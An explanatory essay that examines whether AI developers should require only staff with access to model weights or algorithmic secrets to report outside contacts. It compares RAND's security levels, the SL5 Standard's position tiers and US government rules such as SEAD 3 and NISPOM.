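# Limiting Contact-Reporting Duties to AI Staff with Access to Model Weights or Algorithmic Secrets

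## What is a contact-reporting duty, and what changes if it follows access?

A contact-reporting duty is an employer or government rule that requires staff to report certain outside contacts, relationships or approaches. Governments impose such duties on people who handle state secrets. Since June 2017, US executive branch employees and contractors with access to classified information or in sensitive positions have had to report personal trips abroad and a wide range of foreign contacts, according to Hutzler's *Contractors with Access to Classified Information Now Subject to Heightened Reporting Requirements*. A private employer can write a similar rule into its employment agreements or security policy.

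Some proposals for protecting advanced AI would extend the contact-reporting duty to the companies that develop it, but only for part of the workforce. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard developed with AI companies, government partners and security experts, sorts every position into five levels of sensitivity and starts foreign contact reporting at the third. The question is whether the duty should apply only to people with access to the most valuable material or to every employee.

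A contact report is usually short. The employee names the person, explains how they met and how often they are in touch, and describes anything the person asked for or offered. Employers differ over which contacts count. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE and SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest* (2025) requires staff of that US national laboratory to report living with any foreign national for more than 30 days, whatever the relationship. Staff file these reports through an app for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies. Other rules depend on the strength of the tie. ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) discusses a test from the US clearance process of whether affection, influence, common interests or obligation bind the employee to the foreign person. Applying that test takes a good deal of judgment.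 Some intelligence agencies have gone much further and demanded reports of passive social media connections.

Reports normally go to security staff. Some duties also cover what staff know about their colleagues. A briefing from FISWG, an industrial security group in Florida, tells employees of private firms with classified work to report such conduct to the facility security officer or someone assigned in that officer's place. For AI companies, Thiergart and colleagues want an insider-threat program, an organized effort to detect staff who steal, leak or sabotage, in which security staff work with lawyers and human resources.

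The response to a report depends on its content. The reader may only file a note, which could matter a year later if the same stranger appears in someone else's report. The reader may also advise the employee on how to handle the contact, ask further questions, or open an inquiry. The most serious consequence is a change of access. Thiergart and colleagues provide for suspending a person's access when signs of risk emerge, so an employee who reports honestly may be putting their own work at risk.

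### Kinds of report

Employers ask for rather different things under this one name, and the argument for limiting coverage is not equally good for all of them.

An employee files a routine contact report about an ordinary continuing contact, such as a foreign friend or business partner, because of who that person is. Under a rule like Sandia's, an engineer who moves in with a Brazilian flatmate would file one even if neither of them had done anything suspicious.

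A suspicious approach is an attempt by a person of any nationality to obtain protected information or to recruit, pressure or exploit an employee. OpenAI gives its staff an example in training, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting from October 2026. In the example, a spy repeatedly visits a San Francisco playground with a child, befriends an OpenAI employee who is there as a parent, and works questions about the job into small talk.

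A relationship disclosure covers a personal, financial or professional tie, regardless of nationality, that could create a conflict of interest or give someone leverage over the employee. For example, a researcher would disclose owing a large sum to a business partner or dating an investor in a rival company.

One contact can fall under all of these headings. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and then an OpenAI engineer, with trying to record audio through a device hidden in a company conference room. He also regularly communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who had been trying to hire him for an AI company starting up in that country, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report. The contact itself would call for a routine report, and the prospective job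 for a relationship disclosure. If the offer was also a way to get OpenAI's information, it was a suspicious approach, but nobody has established that it was. Alfozan's attorney called the allegations "wholly out of character", Mint reported, and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording statute and not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

The distinction matters for coverage because the reports are useful for different reasons. Whether a security officer should care about an engineer's Brazilian flatmate depends almost entirely on what the engineer could give away. A report about the playground stranger is useful whether the parent trains models or books travel, because it shows that somebody is looking for information. Relationship disclosures are harder to classify. A debt gives a blackmailer the most leverage when the debtor has access to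 something valuable, but companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to ask employees such as purchasing staff about their ties to suppliers.

### Weights, secrets and the people who can reach them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model; anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls these secrets "algorithmic insights." According to the report, stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains from then on. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before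 publication could have made any language model they trained much more usable.

The thief still needs computing power, data and engineers to gain this advantage, but better techniques let the thief do more with each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

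A spy service has reason to cultivate people who can reach model weights or algorithmic secrets, slowly building a relationship until the person talks or acts. A company can isolate weights on secured servers, so to steal them the service needs someone who will copy a file, lend a credential or weaken a control. For a secret technique, talk may be enough. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that even some of the field's most transformative ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same twenty experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for adversaries at every level of capability. That rating is a small panel's opinion, but thefts have also occurred. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China, according to NDTV.

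Checks at hiring do not deal well with cultivation, because they describe a person on the day they join, and a stranger may approach them later. Aviv Nahum, who runs a startup that sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal that companies traditionally verify who someone is and then trust what they do afterward, so they can miss a threat that develops over time. He has a product to sell, but the point seems right, and it is probably the best reason for asking for contact reports.

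Companies can also reduce the number of people worth cultivating by applying need-to-know, the rule that people get only the information their work requires, whatever their rank or trustworthiness. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relaying a Financial Times article, describes a physical version at Meta, whose Superintelligence Lab is in a building that other staff cannot enter and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A compartment applies the rule to a defined body of sensitive information, which is open only to people named on its authorization list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the central organizing principle for protecting algorithmic secrets, and each of their five security levels from the second up makes the separation stricter.

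An authorization list also identifies the people whom a duty based on access would bind. If a company compartmentalizes its work loosely, the duty will be loosely bounded too. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone there with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because the company stored most of its code in a single repository. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. Even so, such a company would find it much easier to list the people who can access weights than those who can access algorithmic secrets.

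### Whom the duty could cover

A narrow duty applies only to staff with access to model weights or algorithmic secrets. A company-wide duty applies the same rules to every employee. Under a tiered duty, everyone reports some things, and staff with more sensitive access report more. For instance, a company might require all employees to report suspicious approaches but ask for routine reports of foreign contacts only from staff with access to weights.

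The argument for narrow coverage is that it puts the burden on the staff who could do the most harm. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues similarly that most employees at an AI company need only light vetting before they are given access, and that the most rigorous checks should be reserved for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. The same reasoning applies to contact reporting, perhaps more strongly, because a reporting duty intrudes on private life for as long as the job lasts.

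The number of reports is another reason to limit the duty. The same article cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that as of July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. For many of them, a rule about routine foreign contacts would cover parents, old classmates and close friends. If a company imposes that rule on everyone, its security staff have to find the rare report that matters among a great many irrelevant ones.

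Supporters of wide coverage start from what the spy can see. An outsider does not have the authorization list. The stranger at the playground knows only that the other parent works at OpenAI, and asks questions partly to find out what that parent can reach. An employee with no access to secrets can still introduce the stranger to someone who has it, repeat what they overheard at lunch, or move to a more sensitive job next spring. OpenAI evidently worries about people at the edge: it tells staff to wipe down whiteboards in case kitchen and cleaning workers are compromised, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. A narrow duty would be unlikely to cover those workers. (If a contractor employs them, a company-wide duty might not either.)

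Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different reports in mind. The argument about burden is mostly about reporting flatmates and classmates, while the argument about the edge is mostly about reporting strangers who ask questions. A tiered duty tries to take advantage of this difference.

A narrow duty would not end all reports from other staff, because they could still volunteer them. A receptionist who thinks a new acquaintance is too curious, for example, could still tell the security team. The case for extending the duty to the receptionist therefore assumes that a requirement would bring in reports that an invitation would not, and that enough of those reports would be worth having. Someone could accept the argument about what spies can see and still doubt those assumptions.

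### What AI developers have disclosed

No press coverage found up to December 2026 describes a contact-reporting duty at an AI developer or identifies the staff it covers. The coverage does describe other security measures. Mint reported that OpenAI warns employees in training that outsiders may offer money, listen in cafes or attempt seduction, and that staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. World Journal's *頂尖AI公司防間諜 要求員工別做「這些事」* reports that OpenAI staff are to leave clothing with the company's logo at the office, and that Anthropic reminds its staff to hide their badges when they go out. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. According to Constantin, it has also recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff.

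None of these measures amounts to a duty to report. A company that trains staff to recognize spies presumably wants them to report any they meet. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company's filing for a stock market listing warns investors that outsiders could press employees to share sensitive data, so Anthropic has an evident interest in hearing about such pressure. But a warning to staff leaves them to decide whether to report. Some developers quite possibly do have a binding rule, which one would expect to find in a code of conduct or an employment agreement. These press accounts do not cover such documents.

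In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent identical letters to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. They asked how each company vets and monitors people in "privileged access roles", and how many Chinese nationals have direct or indirect privileged access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets". The senators also defined the group by access, though "indirect" and "weight-adjacent" could cover many people. Neither question covers whether those people must report a stranger's interest in their work.

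## What do security proposals for AI developers ask, and of which staff?

Two published security frameworks for AI developers include a reporting duty that depends on access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, at the US research organization RAND, describe one for staff who can reach a company's most sensitive algorithmic secrets. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, applies one to staff in the upper three of five position tiers. Both documents are mostly about servers, encryption, buildings and supply chains, and neither spends more than a sentence on the duty, so readers have to infer much of how many people would have to report and what they would report.

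Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their RAND framework descriptive, so "proposal" is a slight stretch. It tries to identify what a company would probably have to do to protect a particular secret from an adversary of a particular strength. The researchers take no position on which secrets deserve protection, and they warn companies not to use the levels as a compliance checklist. The report lists relationship reporting among the things a company would probably need if it hoped to hold off most foreign intelligence services, but it does not advise OpenAI or Anthropic to adopt the practice.

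### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale for algorithmic secrets runs from insight security level 1 (ISL1) to ISL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed each level to stop an adversary of matching strength, which they measure by people, time and money. The levels are cumulative, so a company at ISL4 also keeps every measure from ISL1 to ISL3. The table gives the main personnel measures at each level and the people they cover.

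| Level | Adversary | Main personnel measures | Staff they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Nondisclosure agreements that name algorithmic secrets | Staff with access to the secrets |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists: one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Security training | Researchers with access to the secrets |
| | | Exit procedures | Departing staff and contractors |
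| | | A protected channel for reporting security concerns | Staff generally |
| ISL3 | Crime groups: ten people, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Background screening of new hires | "Relevant roles", such as secret-heavy research and security |
| | | Spot checks | Staff with access to the secrets |
| | | Nondisclosure agreements for each compartment | People admitted to that compartment |
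| ISL4 | Leading state services: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Relationship disclosure | Staff with access to "top sensitivity" secrets |
| | | Travel restrictions and preapproval | Staff with access to the secrets |
| | | Insider-risk surveillance | Staff who handle critical secrets |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations: 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Government clearance or an equivalent check | People with access to specific secrets |
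| | | Tighter travel restrictions | Researchers |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make weaker claims about the higher levels. They think a system at ISL3 can "likely thwart" crime groups and insiders, but they say only that someone could plausibly claim ISL5 would stop most of the strongest states' highest-priority operations.

Very few of the measures in the table apply to the whole workforce. RAND specifies security training for researchers who have access to the secrets, though a company might well give it to everyone. Background screening is likewise for "relevant roles", although many employers screen all new hires. In the first three levels, only the exit procedures and the reporting channel cover staff regardless of access, and much of the exit procedure is removing access.

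The reporting channel is the closest thing to a company-wide measure on contacts, but staff have no duty to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for policies and mechanisms that let staff report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. A receptionist with an overly curious acquaintance could presumably report the acquaintance this way. At ISL3, people inside a compartment also learn how to report suspected violations of its rules, but this measure doesn't mention outside contacts.

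Relationship disclosure belongs to ISL4, so a company could reach ISL3 without requiring anybody to report any outside contact. This affects what the RAND report can show about present practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already have many of the ISL1 and ISL2 measures and could probably begin on ISL3 now, but that ISL4 would change how they operate.

### Relationship disclosure at level 4

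RAND's overview adds 39 measures at ISL4. One requires only that staff with access to "top sensitivity insights" disclose "all relationships that could present conflicts or coercion risks" to the company's insider-risk team.

The rule requires disclosure of certain relationships, not foreign contacts in general, and does not mention nationality. An engineer who owes $80,000 to an American friend would have something to disclose. The engineer with the Brazilian flatmate would not, unless the flatmate, for example, worked for a competitor or had some hold over her. The stranger at the playground would also fall outside the rule at first, because a few chats are hardly a relationship.

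The word "coercion" could widen the duty a lot for some employees, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include extortion in their catalog of attacks and note that it can extend to threats against family members. Suppose an engineer's parents live under a government known for putting pressure on the relatives of emigrants. On a plain reading, her ties to her parents, her brother and her oldest friends could all present a coercion risk. For her the rule comes close to a foreign-contact rule, while a colleague whose family all live in Ohio might disclose nothing for years. Employees have to decide for themselves which ties count, and two careful people could easily reach different answers.

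The definition of covered staff is no clearer. The ISL4 measures in the table cover differently described groups: the travel rules apply to staff with access to secrets, the surveillance program to staff who handle "critical" ones, and relationship disclosure to staff with access to those of "top sensitivity". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not define "top sensitivity". They expect a company at ISL3 to have already labeled its secrets under a formal scheme. They suggest labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", but leave the company to decide which secrets get which label. Relationship disclosure might therefore cover a dozen people if the company reserves the top label for one training method, but it would cover the whole research division if the company gives that label to everything the division writes down.

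As worded, the duty is narrower than the narrow duty usually discussed, because it would miss an engineer who can copy the model weights but has no access to top-sensitivity secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues may have had the usual reasons for narrow coverage in mind, but they give no rationale and do not argue for leaving anyone out. They describe the measures at each level as an estimated minimum, so a company that asked all its employees to disclose such relationships would also meet ISL4. The report therefore supports covering at least the staff with access to top-sensitivity secrets, but it does not show that experts oppose covering more.

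Companies also have little guidance on how to write the rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a government standard where one directly addresses a measure, as with screening new hires and handling departures, but they cite none for relationship disclosure. They also set no deadline and do not say whether a new relationship requires a new report, or what the insider-risk team may do after receiving a report.

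The proposals also do not rely on disclosure to catch people who were already spies when they joined the company. According to the proposals, planted operatives will remain hard to detect, and compartments are the main defense because an operative confined to one compartment can steal only what is in it. Disclosure makes more sense as protection for honest employees who are under pressure or whom someone is starting to cultivate.

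### Do RAND's levels for model weights contain a similar duty?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out RAND's separate scale for model weights, which the 2026 report builds on. To reach a given insight security level, a company must first meet a suitable weight security level (WSL) for the models involved, then add the measures for secrets.

The security levels for model weights may not include a duty to report relationships, or at least not in the form that appears in ISL4. In the later report's overviews of each level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only measures that are new or substantially modified for algorithmic secrets, and leave out those inherited from the weight scale. They list relationship reporting under ISL4, which they would have had no reason to do if WSL3, WSL4 or WSL5 already contained the same requirement. This is an inference from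 how RAND compiled a list, and it does not show that people who handle weights have no relationships worth disclosing.

It would be strange if RAND thought so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took several of the attacks on people in their catalog from Nevo and colleagues, namely bribery, extortion, seduction and the planting of candidates. Someone who can copy weights is an obvious target for all of these. A likelier explanation is that companies can isolate weights more easily than secrets. From WSL2 upward, a company keeps weights on servers and off laptops.

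The gap could matter in practice because a company may choose different levels for its weights and its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organization that aims for WSL4 for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its secrets because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. Such a company would have serious protection against state-backed theft of its models, but its security for secrets would be two levels below the one at which RAND's relationship duty appears. If the inference about the weight scale is right, nothing in either scale would require the company's weight custodians to disclose a debt or a threat.

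### The SL5 Standard's position tiers

The SL5 Standard is named after level 5, the top of RAND's 2024 security scale. It was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025. The task force wants leading AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of deciding to do so. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at AI developers fall short of level 5, and on the default path companies seem unlikely to reach it before AI systems can automate AI research. Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare.

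Thiergart and colleagues wrote their proposal as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. They reprint selected controls word for word and add their own guidance beneath. The duty to report foreign contacts comes from their guidance on the access agreements control, which covers the papers that staff sign before they get access to a company's systems. The government's text for that control mentions nondisclosure, acceptable-use and conflict-of-interest agreements, but not foreign contacts.

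Their guidance depends on a scheme of sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. A company assigns one to every position according to its access to "covered models", meaning models that the company has decided need level-5 protection, and to security-critical infrastructure. It reviews the assignments every year and whenever a job changes significantly. SenL-1 is baseline corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of compartmented weights. (SenL-3 has nothing to do with ISL3. RAND's levels describe how well a whole company protects its secrets, whereas a sensitivity level describes one job in a company that is aiming for level 5.)

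Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. Staff at SenL-3 would also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they would also give notice of travel and acknowledge that certain operations need two people's approval. Custodians at SenL-5 would also accept special protocols and restrictions on what they do after leaving. Staff would sign again at least once a year.

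The published standard includes a contact-reporting duty for AI developers, but only as the three words "foreign contact reporting". It does not define a foreign contact, set a deadline, or specify whether a cousin abroad counts in the same way as a foreign official. For complete requirements, including how to define the tiers, Thiergart and colleagues refer to a separate SenL Framework Document from November 2025.

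The lack of a definition for SenL-3 matters most here, because that definition would determine how many people must report. SenL-5 is presumably a small group, since only its members may enter unescorted the hardened zones where protected systems run. If SenL-3 begins with anyone who can query an unreleased model, it could include most of a company's technical staff. If it begins with people who can change the code that trains the model, it would include far fewer. Describing the SL5 duty as narrow is probably broadly right, since two tiers are exempt, but the standard does not give a headcount.

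The tiers are also unclear for staff who know algorithmic secrets. Thiergart and colleagues count AI research and software among the assets that level 5 should protect, but the rule for assigning tiers mentions only models and infrastructure. A researcher might work out a much cheaper way to train models without ever touching the weights of a covered one. RAND's level-4 disclosure was written for people like her, but under the SL5 tiers she might be at SenL-4 or SenL-2, depending on how the company interprets "access" and what the framework document provides for borderline cases.

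### Some duties for everyone

Contact reporting starts at SenL-3, but other personnel measures in the standard start at SenL-1, the lowest tier. Everyone fills in what Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86", a long background disclosure modeled on the US government's security clearance form. Everyone is also rescreened, every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Monitoring covers all tiers, from periodic criminal checks and account audits in the lowest two to close observation of how SenL-5 staff use compartmented systems.

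The duty to report contacts may not stop with people who have access, because the standard does not list the questions in the private packet. If the packet keeps the government form's questions about foreign contacts, a bookkeeper at SenL-1 would disclose some of her contacts every year and a half, while a SenL-3 engineer would disclose his as they arose. Their duties would differ in timing and detail, but nobody would be wholly exempt. If a company dropped those questions from the packet, the duty would begin at SenL-3.

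Neither framework requires all staff to report a suspicious approach. RAND's reporting channel would accept such a report, and a company that trained its staff would hope for one. The standard's rules for access agreements include no such requirement for SenL-1 and SenL-2. Both texts give minimum or partial lists and neither discusses the question, so I doubt that the omission was a decision to leave those staff out, though it can be read that way.

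### The two duties side by side

The RAND disclosure and the SL5 report would often apply to different people. Under the SL5 Standard, the engineer with the Brazilian flatmate would probably file a contact report if her job was at SenL-3 or above, whether or not the flatmate gave her cause for concern. The engineer in debt to an American friend would not file one, though the debt might come up in his next background packet. Under RAND's wording, only the engineer in debt would make a disclosure.

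A company could reasonably adopt both duties, and the combined rule would be better than the one in either text. But the two duties burden employees differently. In a foreign-contact report, employees give facts they know, such as where a friend was born or which passport he holds. To disclose coercion risks, they have to judge their own weak points, which many people would find harder to write about and more embarrassing to hand over. If people are candid, the RAND version should produce fewer reports per person, with more in each that a security officer could use.

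Each framework also has a gap that the other partly fills. On its face, RAND's duty applies to people with access to secrets and misses those with access only to weights. The SL5 tiers are based on access to models, so they may miss people with access only to secrets. A company that copied either framework would cover fewer staff than a narrow duty calls for, perhaps without noticing.

### What the evidence supports

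RAND's levels are based on expert judgment. In May 2025 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco with ten experts in person and ten more who took part remotely in their own time. Two weeks beforehand, participants received worksheets on which they rated how feasible each attack would be and how well security measures would deal with it. The RAND team combined these yes-or-no ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. The team then compared perceived threat with perceived protection to get "gap scores", used these to find where a draft level looked too weak or needlessly strong, and adjusted the levels accordingly. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews.

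Three of the twenty participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks, and one had expertise in AI research. Whether relationship disclosure works depends on how recruiters operate and how researchers respond to questions about their private lives, so the panel had little expertise relevant to that measure. It was better suited to judging network security. The reasons for the ratings come from fewer than twenty people, because participants who only filled in worksheets contributed ratings but no discussion.

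Participants judged attacks and bundles of measures. Even if they were right that ISL4 as a whole would stop most operations by leading state services, their ratings do not show how much of that protection comes from relationship disclosure rather than isolated networks, shielded rooms or the other measures introduced at the same level. The study did not measure whether staff disclose such relationships when a rule requires it. It also lacked the comparison a company would most want to see, between a duty for a few staff and a duty for all of them.

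The duty first appears at ISL4, although the experts rated human intelligence threats high even from the weakest adversaries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calibrated the levels to balance protection against cost, so the duty may come late because it is burdensome rather than because the threat is rare. Its placement therefore does not show that only staff at companies facing a major intelligence service have anything to report.

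The experts largely agreed that personnel security is critical for protecting secrets. In describing that consensus, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention behavior monitoring and policies for departing employees but not relationship disclosure, so it is hard to tell how much the experts support it.

They disagreed sharply over measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture. Both sides mostly accepted that the security need was real and that strong security would do such harm. They differed over whether the benefit justified the harm in a particular organization, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think depends on how valuable its secrets are. The report does not break this dispute down by measure. Filling in a disclosure form takes far less working time than doing all one's work in a shielded building, so the productivity argument probably applies less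 to relationship disclosure than to most of ISL4. The effect on culture could be larger, especially if colleagues from some countries have to disclose their whole families and others disclose nobody.

A similar split appeared over advanced physical security. Experts from the intelligence world mostly thought it essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money. Relationship reporting also has roots in government security, so opinions about it may well divide in the same way. A panel with ten human-intelligence specialists, or ten AI researchers, might have put the duty at a different level or applied it to a different group.

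The SL5 Standard offers less to test because it includes no ratings of individual measures. Thiergart and colleagues developed it through workshops and months of consultation. They thank security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic by name, but note that a contributor does not necessarily endorse everything in the document. The acknowledgments are not evidence that either company supports foreign contact reporting or already practices it.

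### How much could a company do alone?

Thiergart and colleagues call their five tiers the strongest feasible private-sector imitation of government clearances, but they list as an open question whether private vetting can be good enough against the adversaries they have in mind. In an appendix, they add that they do not yet know how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. They do not list where contact reporting should begin as an open question, although a foreign-contact rule would burden those foreign citizens most.

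Their suggested remedy is government involvement through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach much the same view of ISL5, where staff would need a clearance or an equivalent check to access certain secrets. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists personnel security among the needs a national program should address. In early June 2026, according to Just Security, a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, and it listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help these agencies could give.

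Help with vetting does not give an employee a clearance, and a background check on a new hire does not oblige her to report anything later. But if a company obtained clearances for some of its researchers and gave them classified work, the government's own contact-reporting rules would apply to them, whatever their access agreements with the company required. The company's list of covered staff would then depend partly on who needed classified information, which might have little to do with who could copy the weights.

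## How do US government rules decide who must report contacts?

Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), the main US rule on reporting foreign contacts, would apply to a researcher who took on classified government work. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in December 2016 as Security Executive Agent, the official responsible for clearance policy across the executive branch. It took effect on June 12, 2017. A company designing a narrow reporting duty would probably use SEAD 3 as its first model, because the government has run such a duty on a large scale for years. Under US rules, who must report depends on more than access.

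The Security Executive Agent (2017) applied the directive to two groups. The first is people with access to classified information, whoever employs them. It includes contractors, grantees and consultants, as well as staff of Congress and the courts whom the executive branch has cleared. (The president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices are exempt.) The second is people who hold a "sensitive position", who could do material harm to national security because of the nature of their job, whether or not they have access to classified information.

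The sensitive-position test depends on the damage a person could do. Applied to an AI company, it would probably cover an engineer who runs the login system. She may not be allowed to copy model weights herself, but she could give someone else permission to do so. A narrow duty would leave her out, unless the company counted her power to grant access as access. The SL5 Standard covers some of these cases by basing its tiers partly on access to security-critical infrastructure.

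The test requires someone to judge how much harm each job makes possible. A cautious agency could designate very many positions as sensitive, and the definition alone would not prevent it.

### What covered people report, and when

Covered people must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report a continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national in which they exchange personal information, whether the two met in person or online. Limited or casual public contact is exempt. They must update a report only if the nature of the contact changes significantly.

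A foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen or US national, so the term includes a Canadian neighbor who has held a green card for twenty years. A contact report lists the foreign national's name, citizenship and occupation, along with the nature of the relationship, how long it has lasted, how often the two people are in contact and its current status.

Employees should report an activity before it begins if they can, and otherwise as soon as possible afterward. SEAD 3 sets no deadline in days for reporting contacts. The rules for personal travel abroad are stricter. Employees must submit an itinerary, wait for approval, and report any change of route within five business days of returning.

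The report goes to the agency that sponsors the person's clearance or designated the position as sensitive. Officials there must analyze the report for a possible threat and take appropriate action. Someone who fails to report a contact can lose eligibility for classified work, but reporting one can also put a person's access at risk.

SEAD 3 also requires covered people to alert the agency to warning signs in other covered people, such as unexplained wealth, heavy debt or a refusal to follow security rules. A cleared engineer has no duty under this provision to report an uncleared colleague's unexplained wealth.

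Everyone in both groups has these basic duties. The directive adds more duties according to clearance level or the grade of the sensitive position. In the table, L and Q are Department of Energy clearances.

| Who reports | Foreign ties and travel | Other matters |
|---|---|---|
| All covered people | Personal trips abroad; close or continuing foreign contacts; contact with foreign intelligence | Warning signs in other covered people |
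| Additional duties at Secret, Confidential or L, or in a noncritical sensitive position | Foreign citizenship; foreign passports | Attempts at elicitation, blackmail or coercion; journalists seeking protected information; arrests; bankruptcy or debts over 120 days late; alcohol or drug treatment |
| Additional duties at Top Secret or Q, or in a critical or special sensitive position | All of the above, plus foreign business, bank accounts and property; voting abroad; adopting a non-US child; a foreign flatmate for over 30 days | All of the above, plus marriage; a live-in partner; windfalls of $10,000 or more |

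The *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's (DCSA) checklist for contractors, lists nine activities that only holders of Top Secret and Q clearances must report. Most concern the household or money. The engineer with the Brazilian flatmate would have to report him after a month if she held a Top Secret clearance. With a Secret clearance, she would have to report him only if they had become close or she had told him private things about herself.

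SEAD 3 therefore applies to a narrow group, and its requirements vary by clearance level within that group. Unlike the SL5 Standard, which exempts its two lowest tiers, SEAD 3 requires reports of close foreign contacts even at the lowest clearance. A higher clearance mainly adds questions about home and finances.

### How the duty reaches private contractors

A federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, extends SEAD 3 to companies with classified contracts. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) turned an older manual into this regulation and added the SEAD 3 duties. The regulation took effect in February 2021, and contractors had six months to comply.

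The regulation covers fewer kinds of people than SEAD 3 itself. The Department of Defense applied the reporting duties only to contractor staff found eligible for access to classified information. In *Industrial Security Letter 2021-02* (2021), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors for the department, added people whose clearance decisions are still pending. The industrial program doesn't cover uncleared people who have SEAD 3 duties only because they hold a sensitive position, and DCSA tells them to ask their government customer what to do. The damage test therefore matters much less in the part of the system that most resembles a private employer, probably because the industrial program exists to protect classified information.

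The duty to report also does not depend on whether someone uses classified information. A cleared engineer who has not opened a classified file all year must still report her contacts, and an applicant must start reporting before seeing anything secret. A company that followed this approach would start the duty when it nominated someone for access to model weights, rather than when that person first logged in.

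The regulation treats suspicious approaches separately from these personal reports. Under the current eCFR text of *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, a contractor must tell the government about suspicious contacts with its cleared employees and about efforts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to get unauthorized access to classified information. If the company learns of possible espionage at any of its sites, it must promptly send the FBI a written report. According to FISWG's 2024 briefing, SEAD 3 does not replace the duty to report suspicious contacts.

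This duty falls on the company and is wider than the duty on individual staff. Suppose a stranger offers an uncleared receptionist money to let him into a building where people do classified work. If she tells the security officer, the company must report it. But the reporting section does not clearly require her to tell anyone. It requires the company to make sure cleared employees know what to report, and it has no matching requirement for uncleared employees.

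### One contact under the DCSA test

Almost any friendly conversation involves some exchange of personal information, so the wording of SEAD 3 could cover far more than a security office wants to read. DCSA's 2021 letter narrows it with three criteria:

1. The employee knows the foreign national's name and nationality, or learns them later.
2. The employee gives the other person information that the public could not reasonably be expected to find and that the employee would not willingly make public.
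3. The contact recurs, or the employee expects it to.

*The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a post on a jobs site for workers with security clearances, dates a revision of the letter to May 2024. It still describes a three-part test, and a contact must meet all three parts to be reportable.

Suppose a researcher with a Secret clearance meets a Portuguese academic at a conference, talks with him over coffee about his lecture and exchanges business cards. She does not have to report the contact. If she was there for work, the contact was official, and DCSA does not require a report of official contacts that create no bond of affection or obligation. If she went in her own time, the conversation was still casual and public. She knows his name and perhaps his nationality (a post at a university in Lisbon does not prove that he is Portuguese), but she has told him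 nothing private and does not expect to hear from him again.

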